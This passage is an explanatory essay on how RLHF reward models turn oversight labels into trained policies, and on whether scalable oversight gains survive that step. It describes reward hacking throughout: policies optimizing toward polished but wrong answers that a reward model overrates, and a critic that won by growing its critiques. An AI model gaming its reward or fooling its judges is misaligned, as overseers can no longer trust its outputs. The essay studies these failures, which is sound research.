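# Learned Reward Models Between Better Oversight and Trained AI Policies

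## How oversight labels become a trained policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it for tasks that have no answer key, such as summarizing a document or advising on a design, because people can usually judge an answer faster than they can write an ideal one. Training generates more outputs than people can judge, so developers fit a second network, the *reward model*, to a limited number of judgements and use it to predict how people would judge the rest. The model being trained, called the *policy*, learns to write whatever the reward model scores highly. The *overseer* is whoever supplies the judgements, usually a person but sometimes another AI system. When the overseer is an AI system, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

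All of this depends on overseers who can tell a good answer from a bad one. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, expected that even seasoned experts would soon be unable to assess the work of more capable models reliably. The field of scalable oversight looks for ways to help people, or weaker AI systems, judge work that they could not reliably judge alone. Its experiments often measure only how much more often the overseer is right. But a more accurate overseer produces a better policy only if the reward model captures the improvement, and it isn't obvious how much of it the reward model captures.

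### From two answers to a dataset

One example request from McAleese and colleagues is for a Python function that opens a file only if the file is inside one permitted directory. ChatGPT's solution checked whether the file's path begins with the directory's name. The code is short and looks right, but it is insecure because a symbolic link or a similarly named directory can get past the check. Call this answer *b*. Suppose the policy, given the same request, writes a longer answer *a* that finds the file's true location before comparing directories.

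An overseer now reads both answers and picks the better one. The recorded pick is a *label*. Overseers compare answers instead of scoring each one because people rate more consistently within a comparison than across separate tasks, as McAleese and colleagues observed with their contractors.

Developers then repeat this over thousands of requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, its family of models built from GPT-3. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and the developers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, which produced the starting policy. Labellers then ranked between four and nine answers at a time for the reward model's training set of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking saves labour because a ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons and a ranking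 of nine contains 36. The labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance, so the labels were noisy even though most requests were for everyday tasks such as writing, brainstorming and answering questions.

The dataset is a list of triples, each containing a prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer. Developers can collect the whole list before policy training starts, or keep adding labels on the policy's newer outputs as it changes.

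### Fitting the reward model

The reward model usually begins as a copy of a language model whose last layer the developers replace with one that outputs a single number. Write $r(a)$ for the number it gives to answer *a*. To connect these numbers with the overseer's picks, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}$$

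Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as the gap in *a*'s favour grows. Training adjusts the network so that the picks in the dataset become as probable as possible. In practice it minimizes the logistic loss, which for a single label is

$$-\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(\text{preferred})-r(\text{rejected}))}}$$

Suppose that partway through training, the reward model gives the secure answer *a* a score of 1.2 and the insecure answer *b* a score of 0.2. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability that an overseer prefers *a* is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. If the label says *a*, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap slightly. If the label says *b*, the loss is 1.31 and training narrows the gap much more. With many labels on the same pair, these updates balance when the predicted probability equals the share of overseers who chose *a*. If 73 out of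 100 chose *a*, the gap settles at about 1.

Now suppose that 73 of the hundred overseers miss the security hole and choose *b* because it is shorter and reads well. The gap settles at about 1 in favour of *b*. The loss does not depend on whether they were right, because the reward model is trained to predict what overseers choose, and correctness matters only to the extent that it influences their choices. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward models predicted the choices of the labellers who supplied their training data 72.4% of the time, and the choices of other labellers 69.6% of the time.

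The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change it. A raw score of 1.2 therefore has no meaning by itself, which matters when comparing scores from different models. Developers fix the zero point by convention, for instance by shifting the scores so that the human-written answers average zero.

### Optimizing the policy

The overseer has no part in the last step. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts for it, without any human labels. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The policy $\pi$ tries to maximize

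$$E_{\pi}[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the policy's answer and $\beta$ a number that the developers choose. The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

The penalty uses the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*. For each answer the new policy gives, the calculation divides the answer's probability under the new policy by its probability under the starting policy. The divergence is the average of the logarithms of these ratios. It is zero if training changed nothing. If the new policy gives only half of its former answers, each twice as often, the divergence is log 2, or 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). It measures change of any kind, good or bad. Researchers often use it as a gauge of *optimization pressure*, meaning how far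 training has pushed the policy from where it began.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), an earlier OpenAI paper on training models to summarize Reddit posts, gives two reasons for including the penalty. The penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single style of answer, and it keeps the policy's output close to what the reward model saw in training, because the reward model's scores are unreliable outside that range.

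*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) gives the exact solution to this objective. The best policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. Real training only approximates this, but the formula shows how $\beta$ affects the policy. If the starting policy gives *a* and *b* equally often and the reward model scores *a* one point higher, then with $\beta = 1$ the new policy gives *a* 73% of the time, at a divergence of 0.11 nats. With $\beta = 0.25$ it gives *a* 98% of the time, at 0.60 nats. The reward model and the labels behind it are the same in both cases. A weaker penalty makes the policy favour the higher-scored answer much more strongly, which is good if that answer is the secure one and bad if it is the insecure one.

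### Best-of-n sampling

*Best-of-n* sampling is a simpler way to optimize against a reward model, and it needs no further training. The starting policy writes *n* answers, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The whole procedure behaves like a new policy, and a larger *n* means more optimization pressure.

The best-of-*n* policy's KL divergence from the starting policy is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. The derivation assigns each possible answer a rank *u* between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the starting policy's answers that score no higher. The rank of a single random answer is uniform over that interval, while the rank of the best of *n* has density $n u^{n-1}$, which is concentrated near 1. The divergence is the average of $\log(n u^{n-1})$ under this density. That equals $\log n$ plus $(n-1)$ times the average of $\log u$, which is $-1/n$. *Information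 Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives essentially this proof. The divergence is 0.64 nats for best-of-4, 1.84 for best-of-16 and 5.9 for best-of-1,000.

The formula does not depend on the reward model, so an experimenter can calculate the divergence before scoring any answers. It assumes, however, that repeated answers are rare. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is in general only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. Best-of-*n* can at most double the probability of the better output, so the divergence never exceeds 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as *n* increases. For long answers, where the model almost never writes the same text twice, the formula is close as long as *n* is not enormous.

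KL divergence has a second weakness as a gauge. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that reinforcement learning produces far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a comparable effect on reward. A policy can also drift in ways that increase KL divergence without affecting reward. They concluded that KL divergence is fair for comparing runs of one method but poor for comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n.

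### Where scalable oversight enters

Scalable oversight affects this pipeline only by changing which of the two file-opening functions the overseer picks. With luck, more of the picks favour *a*. The dataset keeps the same format, and the reward model and the policy train in the same way.

The most direct form of help is a *critique*, in which a model reads the question and an answer and lists what is wrong with the answer. OpenAI's CriticGPT (McAleese and colleagues) attaches each comment to a quoted passage. On the file-opening task, it pointed out the insecure path check, so an overseer who reads the comment only has to confirm the flaw. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) had earlier built the idea on the premise that checking a reported bug is easier than finding one. In its experiments on summaries, labellers found about 50% more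 flaws when they had model-written critiques.

Critics also make errors. CriticGPT caught more bugs than the experienced contractors OpenAI paid for code review, but it also reported bugs that did not exist, and a false report can lead an overseer to abandon a correct choice. Contractors working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. CriticGPT was itself trained through this pipeline. Contractors compared critiques, a reward model learned their rankings, and the critic trained against that reward model. Any problem that arises between labels and policy can therefore affect the critic too.

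*Debate* puts AI systems on opposing sides. In the original proposal, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two agents take turns making short statements about a question, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that this assumes telling the truth is easier for the agents than lying. If that holds, an agent that defends answer *b* must defend the insecure check against an opponent with every incentive to expose it. Later versions often give the agents different roles. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a proposer writes and defends an answer, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker model gives the verdict. The paper explicitly treats debate as a way to produce reward labels. It argues that endorsing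 a wrong answer is therefore worse than rejecting a right one, because the first teaches the policy that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while the second only withholds reward.

Assistance can be less structured than either of these. Participants in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) answered questions about a story within a time limit while chatting with an AI assistant. They could ask it for relevant quotations, the best case for each option, or a critique of its earlier replies.

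In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran debate during policy training, without a reward model. A weaker judge model votes eight times on each exchange, and the solver's reward is the share of votes it wins. Because no reward model is fitted, a good result there is not yet evidence that the benefits of better labels survive that step.

### Proxy reward and gold reward

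The *proxy reward* is the score the policy trains on. In the pipeline above, this is the reward model's output, which Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes as at best correlated with how well a chatbot performs. The *gold reward* is the standard that matters, either whether the function is secure or what a careful, fully informed overseer would say about it. The two usually rise together at first, but under enough optimization pressure the proxy reward can keep rising while the gold reward falls, which researchers call overoptimization.

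To observe this, an experimenter must measure gold reward many times, at many levels of optimization pressure. Gao and colleagues point out that this is very expensive with human judges, since the differences between policies are often small and each estimate needs many labels. They instead defined gold reward as the score given by InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. They used that model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. Finally, they optimized against the small models and scored the results with the large one, which costs almost nothing per answer.

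The gold model both labels the training comparisons and scores the final policy, so any gap between proxy and gold scores must arise in fitting the reward model or in optimizing against it. But the overseer in this experiment never makes a mistake, because the researchers always marked the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. To measure the value of better oversight, an experimenter has to add mistakes and decide what kind. The gold model is also only a stand-in, so a policy can look successful by exploiting a blind spot that the model shares with the people who trained it.

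An answer key avoids that last problem. Kenton and colleagues used mathematics questions with known final answers, and Elasky and colleagues used programming and logic puzzles that a computer can check. In both studies, the researchers used the key only for grading and never showed it to the overseer. These tasks need scalable oversight least because, as Kenton and colleagues remark, anyone with such a key would simply train on it. Elasky and colleagues consider it still a hypothesis that findings from such tasks carry over to tasks that no program can check.

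## The bottleneck argument and its premises

Suppose a scalable oversight method works, so that overseers pick the secure file-opening function much more often than they used to. The policy may still end up no better, and the reasons fit into four premises:

1. Better oversight makes the labels more accurate.
2. The policy trains on the reward model's scores, not on the labels.
3. The reward model makes errors on outputs unlike the ones that overseers labelled.
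4. Optimization moves the policy towards outputs that the reward model overrates.

Therefore more accurate labels need not produce a better policy.

The AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI made a closely related argument in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). The argument applies to every method that uses helper systems, such as reward models, to train a main AI system. The main system earns reward by fooling the helper, so training pushes it to do so. FAR.AI thought that scalable oversight guards against outputs that fool the human, but not against outputs that fool both the human and the helper.

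The conclusion is modest because "need not" means only that the failure can happen. How often it happens and how severe it is depend on where the reward model's errors come from.

### Label error, learning error and shift error

A reward model can misjudge an output because the overseers misjudged it, or because the model predicts the overseers badly. Let $g(y)$ be the gold score of an output $y$, $h(y)$ the score that best fits the overseers' judgements of it, and $r(y)$ the reward model's score, all on one scale. Then

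$$r(y) - g(y) = [\,r(y) - h(y)\,] + [\,h(y) - g(y)\,]$$

The gap between the overseers and the gold standard, $h - g$, is *label error*, as when 73 out of 100 overseers prefer the insecure function. The gap between the reward model and the overseers, $r - h$, is *learning error* on the kinds of output that overseers labelled and *shift error* on the outputs that the policy moves to during training. Learning error usually comes from too few labels or too small a network.

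Scalable oversight directly reduces only label error, and it could raise or lower the other two. A small network can easily imitate an overseer who misses the security hole and picks the shorter function. It may have more trouble recognizing the function that finds the file's true location, which an overseer who has read a critique picks. Careful judgements also cost more, so a fixed budget buys fewer of them. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, a 2024 essay, argues that the right balance depends on how much a model learns from each label, and that the best strategy for very capable models might be to collect far fewer, far more expensive labels. But Gao and colleagues found that, even with error-free labels, reward models fitted to fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

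Developers can check for learning error by holding back some labels and testing the reward model on them. *The Alignment Ceiling*, by Lambert and Calandra, puts the best accuracy on such tests at 60 to 75% in practice. That figure also reflects the overseers' disagreements with one another. The tests do not detect shift error, because the held-back labels cover the same kinds of output as the training labels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls the difference between scoring familiar kinds of output and scoring new kinds the reward-model generalization gap.

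### Where the premises can fail

The claim that better oversight improves the labels is false if the assistance is useless or misleading. There is room for improvement: *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites a study in which evaluators missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, participants who chatted with an unreliable assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone and better than they did without help. But *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) calls the record of AI-assisted oversight "promising but mixed", and the debate results of Elasky and colleagues are also mixed. They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing right answers and recognizing wrong ones. Adding a critic raised the score by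 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. In those two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the answer less often once a critic had spoken.

Rejecting this premise doesn't help defend scalable oversight, because if the labels don't improve, there is no improvement for the reward model to lose. An opponent of the argument has to dispute one of the other three premises.

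The premise that the policy trains on a reward model's scores is the easiest to attack, because some training uses no learned reward model. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the judge rewarded the solver directly. Programmers can reward code for passing tests. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) reply in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that these methods swap one imperfect evaluator for another. An AI judge has blind spots, and a test of the final answer accepts correct answers reached by bad reasoning. With DPO, the policy, rather than a reward model, has to extrapolate from the comparisons.

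So a broader premise still holds, namely that the policy trains on feedback from a judge that uses fewer resources than the overseer. Google DeepMind researchers argue in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that this will remain true even if AI assistance lets humans judge any given action. They expect such judges to be less accurate than the oversight they replace and usually weaker than the systems they judge. The broader premise fails only where the overseer has the resources to judge everything the policy trains on.

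A better objection is that a reward model can be more accurate than the labels it learned from, because fitting many labels averages out mistakes that differ from one label to the next. If 73 of 100 overseers choose the secure function, any single label is wrong 27% of the time, but a reward model that fits all hundred ranks the secure function first. The reward model is therefore not simply a lossy copy of the overseer. But averaging does not correct a mistake that most overseers share, and it gives no information about outputs that nobody labelled.

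The premise is false only if the reward model generalizes correctly to the new outputs or the labels already cover them. Generalization is hard to count on. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had come to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy learned to keep apologizing, and the training run collapsed. FAR.AI's own example is the Go program KataGo. Researchers trained an opponent with less than 14% of KataGo's computing budget, and it beat a superhuman version of KataGo 97% of the time. KataGo's excellent results in ordinary positions did not protect it from an opponent that searched for positions it handled badly. Policy training exposes a reward model to a similar search, though usually a less deliberate one.

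The reward model only has to be accurate on the current policy's outputs, and fresh labels on the latest outputs can keep it accurate there. FAR.AI accepts that such corrections help, but sees a significant risk that the policy finds new errors in the reward model faster than people can label them.

The same doubt applies to the DeepMind researchers' preference, in their document, for debate over *weak-to-strong generalization*, which accepts flawed labels and changes the training set-up so that the model generalizes well from them anyway. They favour debate because they are more hopeful about improving the labels than about understanding and controlling generalization. But if developers fit a reward model to the debate verdicts, they still depend on generalization, although from better labels.

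A reward model's errors don't cancel under optimization, even though it underrates some outputs and overrates others, because optimization favours high scores and overrated outputs score higher than they deserve. The last premise can still be false if training doesn't move the policy far. Reinforcement learning only reinforces answers that the policy produces, so an overrated answer that it never produces does no harm, and a strong KL penalty or early stopping keeps many such answers out of reach. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) formalises this dependence on distance in a bound that combines the reward model's error on its own training data with a factor that grows as the policy moves away from that data.

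### A toy case

Suppose a policy's answers to a set of questions are correct 60% of the time, plainly wrong 38% of the time, and wrong but polished 2% of the time. Its reward model rightly scores correct answers above plainly wrong ones, but it scores polished wrong answers highest.

This reward model will look accurate to a developer who tests it on the policy's starting answers. Suppose the developer draws two answers at random and keeps the pair if exactly one is correct. In 45.6% of all draws (2 × 0.60 × 0.38), a correct answer is paired with a plainly wrong one, and the reward model picks the correct answer. In 2.4% of draws, a correct answer is paired with a polished wrong one, and the reward model picks the wrong answer. Its accuracy on the pairs kept is 45.6 out of 48, or 95%.

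With best-of-*n* optimization, the system returns a polished wrong answer if at least one of the *n* answers is one, which happens with probability $1 - 0.98^n$. It returns a plainly wrong answer only if all *n* are plainly wrong, which happens with probability $0.38^n$. Otherwise, it returns a correct answer.

| Answers sampled (*n*) | Correct | Plainly wrong | Polished but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
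| 1 | 60% | 38% | 2% |
| 4 | 90% | 2% | 8% |
| 16 | 72% | 0% | 28% |
| 100 | 13% | 0% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

At first the reward model helps a lot by weeding out plainly wrong answers, and performance peaks at best-of-4. After that there are almost no plainly wrong answers left to remove, so a larger *n* mostly raises the chance of selecting a polished wrong answer. Reinforcement learning with a weak penalty also ends up favoring polished wrong answers. If plainly wrong answers score 0, correct ones 1 and polished wrong ones 2, the exact solution with $\beta = 0.1$ gives polished wrong answers 99.9% of the time.

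Making polished wrong answers rarer helps less than one might expect, because the KL divergence needed to give only those answers grows logarithmically with their rarity. If they are one in 50 of the starting policy's answers, a policy that gives only them, in their original proportions, has a KL divergence of log 50, or 3.9 nats, from the starting policy. If they were one in 50,000, the divergence would be 10.8 nats, only 6.9 more. However, the policy would also have to come across such an answer before training could reinforce it.

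Whether a perfect overseer would fix this depends on why the reward model overrates polish. Suppose the developers labelled 1,000 random pairs of the starting policy's answers. About 24 of the pairs would contain a polished wrong answer and a correct one. A perfect overseer would label all 24 correctly, while an overseer misled by polish would get them all wrong. If the reward model learns from the perfect overseer's labels to score polished wrong answers below correct ones, best-of-1,000 is correct practically every time. Even if it only learns to score the two kinds equally, best-of-1,000 is correct 97% of the time (60 answers in every 62). But 24 labels are not many, and the reward model may not learn this exception when polish is a good sign in hundreds of other pairs.

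Suppose instead that the developers labelled answers from an earlier model that never wrote polished wrong ones. In those pairs, the correct answer was usually the more polished one, so the reward model learned to score polished answers higher. Every label was already right, so a perfect overseer would not change any of them. The developers would fit the same reward model, and the optimized policy would give the same polished wrong answers.

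Labelling outputs produced under more optimization would help. Among the answers that best-of-16 returns, about 40% of random pairs contain a correct answer and a polished wrong one, so 1,000 labels would include about 400 such pairs instead of 24. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* advises that the comparisons should cover the responses the policy is likely to give after optimization.

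### The weak claim and the strong claim

People can mean two things when they call the reward model a bottleneck. The weak claim is that it limits the gains from better oversight, so the policy improves less than it would if the overseer judged every output. The strong claim is that it cancels them, so the policy ends up no better than with the old labels. The strong claim holds only if shift error persists when label error falls and there is enough optimization for shift error to dominate. In the toy case, best-of-4 reaches 90% with the unchanged reward model and 97% with one that ranks every answer properly. At best-of-1,000, the figures are zero and practically 100%.

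An analysis by Gao and colleagues shows what the weak claim looks like on its own. Suppose the reward model's score is the gold score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed. Then each extra point of proxy reward brings on average

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

points of gold reward. If the two variances are equal, half of each point is real. If better oversight cut the noise variance to a third, three quarters of each point would be real. The gold reward never falls, however hard one optimizes, and less noise is always worth having.

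In their experiments, however, gold reward rose and then fell, so the reward models' errors were not harmless in this way. This result makes the strong claim possible but does not establish it, because the labels contained no mistakes for better oversight to remove.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, give the strong claim some support. They trained language models to judge short stories, using labels from a larger gold model, and then used each judge to choose between pairs of a policy's new stories throughout the policy's training. On a fixed set of stories, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold model more often than judges that answered immediately. But in seven of eight matched settings, the gold model rated the policy trained with the judge that answered immediately higher.

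In one comparison, a more accurate judge led to a higher peak in policy performance but a slightly worse finish. Training raised a reasoning judge's agreement with the gold model from 60.0% to 83.2%. The policy that learned from the trained judge peaked at 803 on an Elo scale, which rates policies by their wins in head-to-head comparisons, but fell to 501 by step 460. The policy that learned from the untrained judge was at 542 at that step.

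Other results in the same study count against the strong claim. Among judges that answered at once, the trained judge's policy stayed ahead of the untrained judge's throughout, peaking at 961 compared with 476, and larger judges trained better policies. The two types of judge differed both in training method and in whether they reasoned, and a smaller follow-up with a different gold judge was inconclusive overall. All the trained judges also learned from the same gold model's labels, so Raychev and colleagues compared ways of learning from labels and did not test the effect of label quality.

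## Replacing an expensive overseer with a cheap reward model

The reward model in the toy case did damage because it stood between the overseer and the policy. Developers put it there to save money. Suppose an expert charges $5 to read a critique and judge an answer, and policy training produces 10 million answers. Judging them all would cost $50 million. If the developers buy 50,000 judgements instead, they pay $250,000, plus the cost of fitting a reward model and running it on the 10 million answers. The model then produces 200 scores for each judgement they bought. Researchers call this *amortization* because it spreads the cost of the judgements over many predictions.

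It also saves time. At five minutes per judgement, 10 million judgements take about 417 person-years and 50,000 take about two.

Let $c$ be the price of a judgement, $s$ the price of a reward model's score, $F$ the cost of fitting the reward model, $n$ the number of labels and $N$ the number of answers. The overseer alone costs $cN$, and the reward model route costs $cn + F + sN$. The reward model is therefore cheaper once

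$$N > \frac{cn+F}{c-s}$$

If fitting costs $10,000 and each score costs a tenth of a cent, the reward model becomes cheaper overall than the overseer after about 52,000 answers. Training runs usually need far more. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) trained a policy to summarize Reddit posts with eight passes through roughly 117,000 posts. At one summary per post per pass, that is about 930,000 summaries to score, whereas their dataset held 92,000 human comparisons.

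They also estimated that comparing two summaries costs about $0.67 with a human annotator and about $0.06 with GPT-4 at 2023 prices. The table applies these figures to the example.

| Overseer | Price per judgement | Judging 10 million answers | Buying 50,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI labeller (Lee and colleagues) | $0.06 | $600,000 | $3,000 |
| Human annotator (Lee and colleagues) | $0.67 | $6.7 million | $33,500 |
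| Expert with a critique (illustrative) | $5 | $50 million | $250,000 |

A developer might well pay $600,000 to avoid using a reward model, but almost nobody would pay $50 million. Scalable oversight tends to make each judgement more expensive, because someone has to produce the critique or debate and someone has to read it. The methods expected to give the best labels therefore also depend most on a reward model to extend those labels to more outputs.

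The 2018 DeepMind proposal *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* argued for learned reward models because reinforcement learning needs too many trials (weeks of real-time play for a single Atari game) for a user to comment on each one. Christiano and colleagues had already shown in 2017 that a learned reward could stand in for the user. The proposal adds that developers can check the reward model separately from the policy and can later switch to a more capable learner without starting again.

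### What the reward model does not receive

A debate judge sees more than the answer. In the coding experiments of Elasky and colleagues, the critic could name a specific input on which the proposed program fails. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges endorsed wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often than when only the proposer argued. But the training record usually contains only the prompt, the answers and the verdict. A reward model fitted to these records has to predict, from the program alone, a verdict that the judge reached after seeing the failing input.

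In principle, the reward model still has the information, because the bug is in the program. But it has to find the bug without the critic's help. The loss is more serious when the debaters quote a document that the reward model never receives, because the answer alone may then not determine the verdict.

Suppose a small reward model cannot distinguish between 1,000 file-opening functions, 300 of which have a subtle security hole. An unaided overseer approves all 1,000, while an overseer with a good critic approves only the 700 sound ones. When trained on the second overseer's decisions, the reward model minimizes its loss by giving every function the same score, corresponding to 70% approval. If it has to classify each function as secure or insecure, it classifies them all as secure and is right 70% of the time, the same as the unaided overseer. The critic has removed the label error, but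 learning error has taken its place.

The better labels still help. The whole group now scores below any other kind of function that the overseer approves 95% of the time, so the policy learns to write the safer kind and stops writing the 700 sound functions along with the 300 bad ones.

Lee and colleagues measured both the labels and the reward models fitted to them, which gives a rough idea of how this works in practice. Their large labeller was PaLM 2 L, a Google language model, and their small labeller was PaLM 2 XS, from the same family. All the reward models were the same size as PaLM 2 XS. Both columns show agreement with human preferences.

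| Task and labeller | Labels | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, large labeller, brief prompt | 76.1% | 77.9% |
| Summaries, large labeller, detailed prompt with reasoning | 78.0% | 74.2% |
| Summaries, small labeller, detailed prompt with reasoning | 62.7% | 66.4% |
| Helpful dialogue, large labeller with reasoning | 69.1% | 67.8% |
| Harmless dialogue, large labeller with two worked examples | 72.1% | 69.7% |

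In the first two rows, detailed instructions and a written rationale made the labels 1.9 points more accurate, but the reward model fitted to them was 3.7 points less accurate. Reasoned verdicts may be harder for a small model to reproduce when it scores in a single step, but Lee and colleagues did not test this. They checked the labels on a sample of training pairs, which for summaries included only pairs where the human annotator was confident, and the reward models on held-out pairs. Small differences between the columns therefore mean little, though the reward models can be compared with one another.

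The reward model trained on the better labels had lower test accuracy, but human raters preferred summaries from the policy trained with it 59% of the time, or 55% after an adjustment for length. Lee and colleagues stress that this is one comparison of two policies, but it suggests that some of the improvement in the labels carried over to the policy.

### An AI labeller with and without a reward model

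To see what is lost by using a reward model, Lee and colleagues trained two summarization policies with the same small labeller. For the first, the labeller compared pairs of summaries, and they trained a reward model on those comparisons and the policy on the reward model's scores. For the second, the labeller replaced the reward model and rated each new summary from 1 to 10 during training. The reward was the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the labeller gave to each and rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

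Raters preferred the directly rewarded policy to the starting policy 74% of the time, and preferred the policy trained with a reward model to the starting policy 68% of the time. When raters compared the two trained policies side by side, they chose the directly rewarded one 60% of the time, or 56% after adjusting for length. Lee and colleagues suggest that the policy trained with a reward model did worse because the reward model copies the labeller imperfectly and becomes less accurate as the policy's summaries move away from those the reward model was trained on.

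The reward model probably does not explain the whole gap, however, because the labeller was also doing a different job in each case. The small labeller was poor at comparing pairs. When the researchers swapped the order of the two summaries, it favoured the same position both times in 56% of cases, compared with 18% for the large labeller. Averaging over both orders cancels some of this bias, but the resulting labels agreed with people only 62.7% of the time. Rating one summary at a time avoids the bias.

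The reward model also saved no compute to offset the loss, because it was the same size as the labeller. For scalable oversight, the important case is an overseer too expensive to run on every answer, and the experiment did not test using such an overseer directly. The closest evidence comes from the large labeller, whose labels were used to train a reward model. Raters preferred the resulting policy to the starting policy 71% of the time. They preferred the policy trained directly by the small labeller, without a reward model, 74% of the time, which is at least as good. The two policies were not compared head to head, but a modest overseer applied to every answer may work as well as a much better one applied to a sample.

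However, policies trained with reward models fitted to AI labels did very well against those trained the same way on human labels. For summaries, raters preferred the human-label policy to the starting policy 73% of the time and the AI-label policy 71% of the time, and split evenly when comparing the two directly. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 64% for human labels and 63% for AI labels. For harmless dialogue, raters judged 88% of the AI-label policy's responses harmless, against 76% for the human-label policy. Yet the reward models fitted to human labels predicted human preferences better on all three tasks. Lambert notes that AI feedback is still best known for supplying preference data for reward models.

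### Restoring the evidence, and what it costs

Developers can try to close the gap by spending more on each score. If the overseer costs $5 per judgment, they have a lot of room to do so. At ten cents a score, 10 million scores cost $1 million, compared with $50 million for the overseer to judge everything.

The obvious step is to give the reward model the critique, both when it learns from the verdicts and when it scores the policy, but then a critic has to run on every answer the policy writes. At the GPT-4 prices that Lee and colleagues used, reading 830 tokens (word fragments) and writing a 200-token critique costs about 3.7 cents, or $370,000 for 10 million answers, which is more than the labels cost. Elasky and colleagues found that a full debate is probably unnecessary at this stage, because removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference to their judges and a single critique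 supplied most of the benefit.

Critiques can also introduce new failures. Kenton and colleagues had a judge read a critique of every solution during policy training. In early runs, the critic's output grew much longer, and it soon won on almost every question, whether or not the solution was right. They had to cap critiques at 150 words, which also limited what an honest critic could explain. Half of each training batch went to the critic, and they cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable. Both studies used ready-made AI judges. A reward model fitted to 50,000 verdicts would also have to learn when the critic is reliable, and its labels would cover only the mistakes critics were making when the labels were collected.

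Alternatively, developers can **let the reward model reason before scoring**, so that it writes something like its own critique. Short reasoning is cheap. The rationales in Lee and colleagues' experiments averaged 61 tokens, which adds about $37,000 for 10 million answers at the same prices. Asking the labeller to reason raised agreement with people by only 1.2 to 1.4 points under the brief prompt, and under the detailed prompt it helped only for summaries. When they sampled 16 rationales at a high level of randomness and averaged the verdicts, agreement fell from 78.0% to 72.8%. This remedy may also not work because, in Raychev and colleagues' short-story experiments, reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test but usually trained worse policies.

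The remaining option is to build the reward model from a stronger model, one that can find the security hole without help. In Lee and colleagues' summarization task, agreement with human preferences rose from 62.7% for the smallest labeller to 73.8% for the middle one and 78.0% for the largest. Those labellers were prompted rather than fitted as reward models, but a reward model must also recognize what makes an answer good. A larger model costs more to run on every answer. If the price rises from a tenth of a cent to a cent per answer, the bill for 10 million answers rises from $10,000 to $100,000, which is still less than half the $250,000 spent on labels. On these figures, pairing a $5 overseer with a tiny reward model saves too little to be worthwhile, at least if the larger model predicts the verdicts better.

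### When the reward model is better than its labels

A strong reward model might outperform the overseer. It could average out mistakes that differ from label to label. If it already knows a good deal about code, it could also avoid mistakes that the overseers share, provided the labels mainly determine which parts of that knowledge it uses.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels. For comparison they trained the large model on correct labels, which gives a ceiling. Their measure is the *performance gap recovered*:

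$$\frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

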